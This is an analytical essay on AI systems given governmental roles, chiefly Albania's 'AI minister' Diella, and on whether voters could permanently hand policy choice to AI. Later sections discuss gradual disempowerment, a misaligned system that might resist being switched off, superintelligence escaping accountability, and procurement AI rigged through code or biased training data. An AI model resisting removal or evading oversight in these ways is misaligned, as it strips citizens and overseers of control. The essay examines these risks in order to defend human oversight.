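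Accounts differ on why there was no proper debate. Semini writes that the speaker cut it short because of the noise. Tirana Times' *Albania’s Fourth Rama Government Approved Without Debate* (2025) blames the majority and reports that the speaker called the vote immediately after the video. The European Union's delegation said it was regrettable that the public had missed a full debate.

The Socialists had enough votes to win regardless of any debate, but members lost an obvious chance to ask Rama what Diella would be allowed to decide and who would correct its mistakes. Their vote did not settle those questions, because Diella was not on the list of ministers they voted on.

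### What a minister has to be

The constitution assumes throughout that a minister is a person.

| Requirement | The 16 human ministers | Diella |
|---|---|---|
| Must be eligible for parliament, which is open only to adult citizens | Eligible | Not a citizen, as its speech to parliament acknowledged |
| President appoints, on the prime minister's proposal | Begaj's second decree | No appointment in either decree |
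| Swears an oath before the president | September 19 | No oath |
| Signs the cabinet acts it proposes, along with the prime minister | Each minister signs | Rama would have to sign |
| Answers questions from members of parliament | Each minister answers | Rama would have to answer |
| President dismisses, on the prime minister's proposal | Possible at any time | Nothing to dismiss it from; Rama can have it changed or switched off |

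The constitutional obstacle to an AI minister is Article 103, which allows anyone who could be a member of parliament to become a minister. DW instead cites Article 100, which it says requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person, but that article covers how the cabinet takes decisions. DW's conclusion still holds, and the lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that the idea of an AI minister has no basis in the constitution.

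In its defense, the Diella avatar recited a speech saying that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", but of duties, accountability and transparency. But the system lacks accountability, since parliament cannot usefully question it and no court can punish it.

A more convincing defense is that "minister" is just a catchy name for a software project that Rama runs. On that reading, the decree makes clear that Rama is to blame if the software goes wrong. This improves on Sweden's law on automated decisions, which lets a committee delegate power to software without naming anyone to look after it.

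People can blame Rama for Diella, but removing him is harder. One-fifth of the members of parliament, or 28, can propose a vote of no confidence, but it succeeds only if at least 71 agree on a new prime minister. The main opposition coalition won 50 seats, so it could force a vote over Diella but could not win it without help from the Socialists.

Sali Berisha, the opposition leader, promised to challenge Begaj's decree in the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*. It is unclear whether his party filed the case or whether the court ruled on it. One weakness of such a case is that the court could find that the decree merely gave the prime minister an extra task. The Albanian Government's website, rather than the decree, calls Diella "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence".

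### The job and the chatbot

Rama promised that with Diella, "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible". In a tender, companies submit competing bids for a public contract. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes Diella's announced task as assessing each bid independently and objectively.

Nobody has shown that Diella has assessed a tender. According to the government's profile, Diella had handled 972,000 interactions on e-Albania by September 2025, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal. The profile does not mention tenders among Diella's tasks. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that Diella made decisions, and the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot". bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the stated plan was for Diella to eventually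 help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders. The government said Diella's decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how Diella would do the work.

Diella may not be the system that eventually examines bids. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper for the European Movement in Albania, concludes from public information and inquiries that the government's technology agency will buy a different AI system for procurement. Parliament authorized some uses of AI when it amended the procurement law in 2024, a year before Rama's announcement. According to Brojka, the amendments allow AI to help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions, pause and restart tenders when someone complains, and monitor contracts. This list does not include choosing the winner, and the amendments do not identify which institution is liable if the AI goes wrong.

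The corruption that Rama wants to fight is real. Brojka cites figures showing that Albania has prosecuted 30 former high officials in corruption cases and convicted 10 officials. Software has no relatives to favor and can't benefit from a bribe. If it applied published criteria to every bid and kept a record, a losing company could check the result more easily than it could check an official's private judgment.

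But people can rig a tender without bribing whoever compares the bids. For example, an official could require bidders to have built three tunnels in Albania in the past five years, knowing that only one company has. An AI system that applied this rule correctly would choose that company every time. A system trained on past tenders could also learn to prefer the companies that corrupt officials favored, as Brojka warns, even though its choices would look impartial.

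Kayser-Bril warns in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that a system nobody can audit would reduce the risk that someone notices officials colluding with companies. Someone could change its code or training data to favor certain bidders and leave no trace. There is no evidence that anyone in Albania planned this, but the possibility is a good reason to let outsiders test a procurement system before it handles real money.

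Rama also planned to transfer decisions on tenders gradually from ministries to the AI. The system is meant to take politics out of procurement, and the transfer would reduce the influence of individual ministers and officials. But it could also give Rama more control over procurement, because the decree makes him responsible for how the AI works.

A more limited use of AI would avoid much of this danger. Brazil's comptroller general uses a system called Alice to check tenders for signs of fraud, and people decide how to respond. An auditor or a losing bidder can still find what Alice misses, whereas if an AI system that picks winners is biased, its biased choice is already the official result.

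### The agency that built Diella

The National Agency for Information Society, known by its Albanian initials, AKSHI, developed Diella with Microsoft's help. AKSHI also runs e-Albania and the state's databases, and buys much of the technology they need. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that in December 2025 a special anti-corruption court ordered restrictions, including house arrest, on senior AKSHI officials.

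Prosecutors suspect that officials rigged AKSHI's tenders in favor of a criminal group and took kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. As of August 16, 2026, prosecutors had charged four people but indicted none of them, bne IntelliNews reported, drawing on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors accused the agency's director and deputy director of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organization. The other two people charged were the owners of two technology companies. The investigation was still open a month later, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

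Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, so the case is not evidence that anyone built the system corruptly. The case matters because, if Brojka is right, an agency whose leaders are accused of rigging tenders would run the next one, for an AI system meant to prevent rigging.

An AI system that scores bids better would not protect losing bidders from being frightened out of appealing. Prosecutors suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Appeals help expose problems in procurement because losing bidders have the motive and the knowledge to complain.

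Belinda Balluku, a human minister from the same cabinet, is facing consequences that Diella cannot. Prosecutors summoned her in October 2025, when she was deputy prime minister and infrastructure minister, and charged her over a tunnel project soon afterward. In November 2026, *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (Tirana Times, 2026) reported that she faced trial in a case involving €400 million in public contracts. The court may acquit her, but prosecutors knew whom to summon because a named person had held the office. If an AI system had awarded those contracts, they would first have had to find out who set its criteria, who had access to it and which version was running.

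### The woman in the video

Diella has the face and voice of Anila Bisha, who has acted for almost 40 years. According to Bisha's court filing, she signed a contract in December 2024 that let the government use her face and voice for one year for the assistant on e-Albania. She learned that Diella had been made a minister from the live broadcast of Rama's announcement. She told Shehu that she and her family laughed at first, but people began to call her "Minister Diella" in public, and she worried about what the avatar would say in parliament.

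Bisha sued Rama, the cabinet, AKSHI, and a private company that helped produce the avatar. She asked for €1 million in damages and an order suspending the use of her image, which the Administrative Court was due to consider on February 23, 2026. The government rejects the claim and denies misusing her likeness.

The dispute is about privacy and contract rather than democracy, but it also depends on what a permission covered. Bisha's lawyer argues that she agreed to one use and the government went on to another. Parliament could make the same complaint if an assistant it knew as a help desk started to judge bids. Either complaint would have to be against a person or an institution, and Bisha has not named Diella as a defendant.

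### Seats on a board and in a cabinet

Other governments have also included AI systems among their decision-makers. In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board of directors with a vote, which gives it more formal power than Diella has. On a seven-member board, an AI with one vote decides the outcome whenever the six humans split evenly.

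Directors are supposed to supervise a company's managers. If the managers' staff maintain the AI, choose the documents it sees and write its instructions, the managers gain influence over one of the board's votes. A human director can also be loyal to the managers, but owes legal duties to the company and can lose money or reputation by neglecting them.

The United Arab Emirates, which also plans to use AI in lawmaking, announced in June 2025 that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. This title is more accurate than Diella's because it makes clear that the system only advises. People can still be misled about where an AI adviser's advice comes from. In March 2023, Romania's prime minister presented Ion, an "AI councilor" that was supposed to summarize what citizens wanted, and held a live conversation with it. Kayser-Bril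 reports that the conversation later turned out to be staged, and that Ion's website stopped working in early 2025.

### Candidates who promise to obey

Some candidates have tried to bring AI into government through elections. Andrew Gray stood for the British Parliament in a 2023 by-election in northern England and promised to be guided by Polis, software that collects people's statements and finds where they agree. He won 99 of about 36,000 votes. In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot make the decisions. He won 327 of about 11,500 votes.

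The law is more favorable to such candidates than to Diella because they are people. Voters would elect Gray or Miller, who would hold the office, sign the papers and be held responsible, but the difficulty is the promise these candidates make.

Many constitutions ban binding mandates, which are instructions that a member of parliament must obey. Germany's Basic Law frees members from orders and instructions, the French constitution declares any binding mandate void, and Albania's has a similar rule. The French ban goes back to 1789, when delegates to the Estates General arrived with written instructions from their electors. Delegates who followed these instructions strictly could not accept a compromise that their electors had not foreseen. Edmund Burke had made a related argument in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them judgment as well as hard work.

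These bans do not stop members from following advice. A member who always votes as a party leader or a chatbot recommends is within the law. But no court will enforce a promise to do so, and members keep their seats if they break it. (Miller wanted an executive post, which such bans do not normally cover, but a mayor's promise to obey a chatbot raises the same problem.)

A supporter could argue that the promise gives voters more control. Human candidates are vague about most issues and change their minds after the election. Voters could ask a chatbot how it would have voted on 500 past bills and compare its answers with their own. A voter who agreed with it on 450 would know far more about their future representative than voters usually do.

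That knowledge is useful only if the chatbot stays the same, and the supplier may replace the model a year into a four-year term. Although voters would have chosen the chatbot, the member's staff would have a large say in how it voted, because they would have to describe each new bill to it. They might get one answer if they called a bill "protection for tenants" and another if they called it "price controls on housing".

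Under a real binding mandate, voters write the instructions. Gray's promise comes closer to this than Miller's, because Polis works from what people submit. But if 2,000 of a district's 75,000 voters took part, fewer than 3% would be instructing the member on behalf of everyone else. All voters would have had an equal vote in the election, but only those with the time and interest to take part would have a say in the instructions.

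A promise like Miller's therefore probably gives voters less control than they have over an ordinary politician. Constituents can bring new facts to a representative who is free to change course, but one who sincerely obeys a chatbot can only pass the facts on and do what it says. The ban on binding mandates protects voters here because it leaves the member free to refuse a terrible recommendation. Voters who wanted strict obedience can choose someone else at the next election.

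A candidate could more usefully promise to publish the chatbot's recommendation before each vote, along with the exact question and the chatbot version used, and to explain every decision not to follow the recommendation. Voters would then see both the advice and their representative's judgment. Explanations would take time, so it would make sense to ask for them only on important votes. They should cover votes that follow the advice too, because otherwise a member who always agreed with the chatbot would have little to explain.

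## Whether voters could hand policy choice to AI for good

If voters gave an AI system permanent power to choose policy, they could not replace it the way they can replace a politician who obeys a chatbot. In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much decision-making people should ever hand over to AI.

### What the companies said

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 25, 2026) describes a view that sources told Axios was common inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The view is that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Supporters argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, keeping humans in control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving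 cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show that the cars are safer. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei responded the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing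 a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future," and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei later accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which is more than a slogan if the company acts on it.

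Also on November 30, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that elected governments must shape AI's future. Taken literally, "always" would rule out a handover even if voters approved it, though Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction.

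In public, all these leaders reject rule by AI, but it is less clear what they would count as ruling. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is easy to apply to driving a car, but harder to apply to distributing resources. Mills points out that in a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they "think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps based on human values. Amodei was not recommending this, but a system with that job would decide who gets what, which is a large part of what elections are about.

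Others expect a handover without wanting one. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball's view that people in the industry accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. An AI developer quoted in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) said that rule by AI was not their preferred outcome but was better than everyone dying.

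If people let an AI system take power only because they are resigned to it, they have not authorized it. A handover would have its best claim to authority if voters chose it knowingly. Suppose a country holds a fair referendum on letting an AI system choose all public policy permanently, and 80% vote yes.

### Can a people give itself away?

In section 141 of the *Second Treatise* (1689), Locke argues that a legislature cannot transfer its power to make laws, because the people gave it authority "to make Laws, and not to make Legislators". American limits on delegation rest on a similar idea. This argument would rule out a parliament handing over power by its own vote, but not a referendum to do so, because Locke also holds that the people may decide who makes their laws.

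Locke's other arguments limit what the people themselves can give. Nobody can transfer more power than they have, and in Locke's view nobody has arbitrary power over their own life or anyone else's. Even a unanimous people could therefore give an AI system only limited power, which it would have to use for the public good and through settled laws. Locke bases this partly on the law of God, which many voters would not accept as a reason. But they could still accept that nobody has arbitrary power over other people. If so, even 80% of voters could not give an AI system that power.

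Locke also describes early communities that trusted a good ruler without conditions. Later rulers were "of another Stamp", and people did not feel safe until they had given lawmaking to an assembly. An update or a new owner could change an AI system as much as a new ruler changed those governments.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau denied that a people could give away its sovereignty. In "That Sovereignty Is Inalienable", a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he argued that a people can hand over its power but not its will. He thought a people could say that it wants what a ruler wants today, but not that it will want whatever the ruler wants tomorrow, and that it stops being a people if it promises simply to obey.

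Rousseau's objection seems too strong, because people bind their future selves whenever they borrow money or sign a treaty. But a borrower knows how much to repay and when, while voters who approved the referendum would be agreeing to decisions about wars and taxes that nobody had yet imagined. The objection is therefore much weaker against handing over one well-defined task. Rousseau also accepts a ruler's commands as the people's will if the people are free to oppose them and do not. An AI system's decisions could meet that condition, but only while voters could still overrule them.

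In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill thinks the law should not enforce a contract in which people sell themselves into slavery, because we normally respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, and this choice would end it. Mill generally lets people take risks. In the same chapter, he says an official who sees someone about to cross a dangerous bridge should normally warn them and let them decide, unless the bridge is certain to fail and there is no time for a warning. Unlike a slave, someone who survives a foolish crossing can make other choices afterward.

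The comparison with slavery is imperfect, because citizens under an AI government might keep their jobs, religions and marriages. But the AI would make the laws on all three, so citizens would keep them only as long as it allowed. The referendum is also worse than Mill's slavery contract in one way, because the majority would give up the freedom of the 20% who voted no as well as their own.

### Voters who were never asked

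The referendum would also bind people who were too young to vote or not yet born. Rousseau argues in *The Social Contract* that even if people could give themselves away, they could not give away their children.

Suppose 80% of voters approve the handover, and new voters then replace 2% of the original electorate each year, at the same rate among supporters and opponents. After 19 years, 62% of the original voters remain, and those who voted yes make up 49.6% of the electorate (80% × 62%). They are no longer a majority, even if none of them has changed their mind. After 50 years, the handover is still in force, but nobody in the electorate voted for it.

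Binding later voters cannot be wrong in itself, since every generation leaves the next one laws, debts and nuclear waste. But a permanent handover to AI would bind them more tightly than a law, which they can repeal, or a debt, which they can decide how to pay. Germany's constitution comes closer to a permanent decision, because it forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. That clause, however, protects later voters' power to choose, which a permanent handover would remove.

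If majorities have authority because everyone gets an equal say, a referendum that permanently handed policy choice to AI would undermine its own authority. It would give today's voters a final say that no later voter could have. It might still treat today's voters equally, since they would all lose their power together.

### Promises that governments break

A good case for delegation is that elected governments struggle to make credible long-term promises. Suppose a government promises to keep a carbon tax for 30 years, and a company is considering a clean steel plant that will make money only if the tax lasts. The company may not build the plant, because the next government could abolish the tax to win votes. If an AI system controlled the tax and voters could not remove the system, the company could rely on the promise. This benefit would come from the delegation being permanent, as long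 as the system kept the tax in place.

The system might also govern better. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls this the strongest argument for rule by AI. If institutions are legitimate because they produce just results, then a system that produces better results has a claim to rule. But people would still need an independent way to judge the results. Rost warns that a system far more capable than its overseers might be the only one able to tell whether a measure of success captures what people care about. If the system reported that its policies had raised welfare by 3%, and only it could check the figure, its record would give people no reason to trust it.

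Democracies already use independent central banks to keep promises that politicians might break. Elected officials are tempted to stimulate the economy before an election even if this causes inflation later, so legislatures let the bank set interest rates. The bank's mandate is narrow. In Britain, for example, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. Parliament could end this arrangement with an ordinary law.

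Rost examines how legislatures keep such banks accountable and why the same methods might fail with a superintelligent system.

| Check | Central bank | Superintelligent system |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Publishes minutes that economists can criticize | May reason in ways that people cannot follow |
| Answering questions | Testifies to legislators, whose own economists can assess the answers | May give explanations that nobody can assess |
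| Consequences | Can lose its leaders through the appointments process | Has no leaders to replace, and may be able to avoid penalties |

A central bank can be held to account by making it explain its decisions, questioning it, and replacing its leaders. If it explains itself badly, the other two checks may still work. With a superintelligent system, all three could fail at once, because each depends on people being able to judge the system's work.

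The European Central Bank is harder to control than most central banks, since its mandate is in treaties that EU countries can change only by unanimous agreement. So democracies sometimes accept a delegation that is very hard to reverse. But the bank's main task is to keep prices stable, and anyone who shops can see roughly how well it is doing. Voters would have no comparable way to judge an AI system with power over all policy.

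A narrow mandate may also grow. Rost describes how legislators who see a system do well in one field might give it another, and then another. They would authorize each step, but nobody would have voted on the combined mandate. An emergency could also expand the mandate if the system exceeded its powers, succeeded, and received approval afterward. A legislature could slow this growth by requiring a separate vote on each new field.

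### From lotteries to Landru

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has proposed replacing elected legislatures with people chosen by lottery. Each subject, such as farming or tax, would have its own legislature of about 300 people serving three-year terms. Guerrero expects better laws that are closer to public opinion, partly because rich interests would gain less by influencing members who have little power and soon leave.

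In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) replies that if good results and responsiveness are all that matter, a capable enough AI would be better still. Slater imagines a system called Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*, that uses surveys and social media to learn what people want, gives everyone's views equal weight and can change policy at once. Politicians follow its proposals for years, until one ignores its advice, with bad results. The angry public then votes in a referendum to adopt Landru's proposals automatically.

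Slater thinks this society has lost something even if Landru always picks the policies that well-informed citizens would have picked. An assistant who orders office furniture without permission wrongs their employer, even if the employer would have ordered the same furniture. If the assistant has general permission, they do nothing wrong, but the employer still has not chosen the furniture. Slater argues that a society, like a person, governs itself only if it keeps making important decisions and can take responsibility for them. A single referendum cannot make a society self-governing for decades afterward. The public would have to vote regularly, and at least some people would have to understand the reasons for Landru's policies well enough to explain them to everyone else.

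Slater does not settle how often people would have to vote or how specific the votes would have to be. A supporter of Landru could offer a vote every four years on whether to keep it. That vote would bundle many policies together, but so do ordinary elections, which Slater accepts as authorization. The offer would answer much of the objection if voters had a real alternative, as they do when several parties are ready to govern. If only Landru could run the country, voting it out would lead to chaos.

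### Taking power back in practice

In Britain, by long tradition, no parliament can bind a later one, so even a statute declared permanent could legally be repealed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) instead uses a practical test, under which surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it. By this test, a handover might be irreversible even if Parliament had the legal power to repeal it, or reversible despite being permanent in law.

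Suppose an AI system has written the national budget for 20 years. Parliament can repeal the system's powers in an afternoon, but it would then need another way to produce a budget. The officials who last prepared one have retired. The records list every grant and tax rate, but not why the system chose them or which hospitals would close if one changed. The opposition has never had to write a budget. Banks and local councils have built their plans around the system's forecasts, and the only company that could supply a replacement went out of business years ago.

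*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Wang wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, describes how a whole economy could reach this point without anyone intending to give up control. Each organization hands decisions to AI because its competitors do, until people have lost the skills to take over and removing the AI would risk collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that people might not notice, because they could become richer while losing influence over how the economy uses its resources.

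Dependence threatens self-government when people cannot do without whatever makes their decisions. We also depend on electricity and could not give it up without disaster, but this does not stop us from governing ourselves, because a power grid does not decide policies such as the tax rate.

A country could preserve its ability to take back power by having officials write a complete budget every year, even if Parliament normally adopted the AI's version. Every few years Parliament could adopt the officials' budget to check that it worked. This would be expensive, and the officials' budget might well be worse. Governments would be tempted to cancel the exercise after a decade without problems, although by then few people would remember how to manage without the AI.

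### What a 5% risk is worth

The following numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on being able to reverse a handover. Suppose there is a 95% chance that an AI system would serve voters well. If it does, a permanent handover is worth 10 units more than ordinary government, and a revocable one is worth 9, because companies trust its promises a little less. If it does not, it causes 10 units of harm a year. Voters who can remove it do so after two years and lose 20. If they cannot, the harm continues for 20 years and they lose 200. The expected values are:

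Permanent: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5

Revocable: 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 20 = 7.55

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Permanent | Revocable |
|---|---|---|
| As above | −0.5 | 7.55 |
| 99% chance that the system serves voters | 7.9 | 8.71 |
| 99.9% chance that the system serves voters | 9.79 | 8.97 |
| Permanent failure costs 100, not 200 | 4.5 | 7.55 |
| Half of attempts to remove a bad system fail, at a cost of 200 | −0.5 | 3.05 |
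| All attempts to remove a bad system fail, at a cost of 200 | −0.5 | −1.45 |

The permanent handover's expected value is only slightly negative, and it would rise to 1.6 if the chance of success were 96% instead of 95%. The revocable handover's advantage is much less sensitive to the assumed numbers. At a 95% chance of success, it would still be better than the permanent handover even if its benefit were only 1 instead of 9. The permanent handover is better only if the chance of success is above about 99.4%.

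The last row shows why a legal right to revoke is not enough. Voters who can never use it do slightly worse than under an openly permanent handover, because they face the same risk and companies still trust the system's promises less. The right's value depends on the chance of removing a system that has gone wrong. That chance may be lower than the chance of removing one that works well, since a system that serves voters would probably let them switch it off and one that does not might resist.

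These numbers don't include the value of having a say, which would be a further reason against a permanent handover. They are also based on the assumption that ordinary government carries no comparable risk of disaster. If it does, both kinds of handover look better, but the gap between them stays the same.

Supporters of a permanent handover would have to show that the chance of success exceeds 99.4%. If trials were independent and alike, supporters would need about 540 without a failure to be 95% confident of this. A country can make a permanent handover only once. It could try a revocable system first, but the system's good behavior while voters can still remove it may not predict how it will behave after they lose that power.
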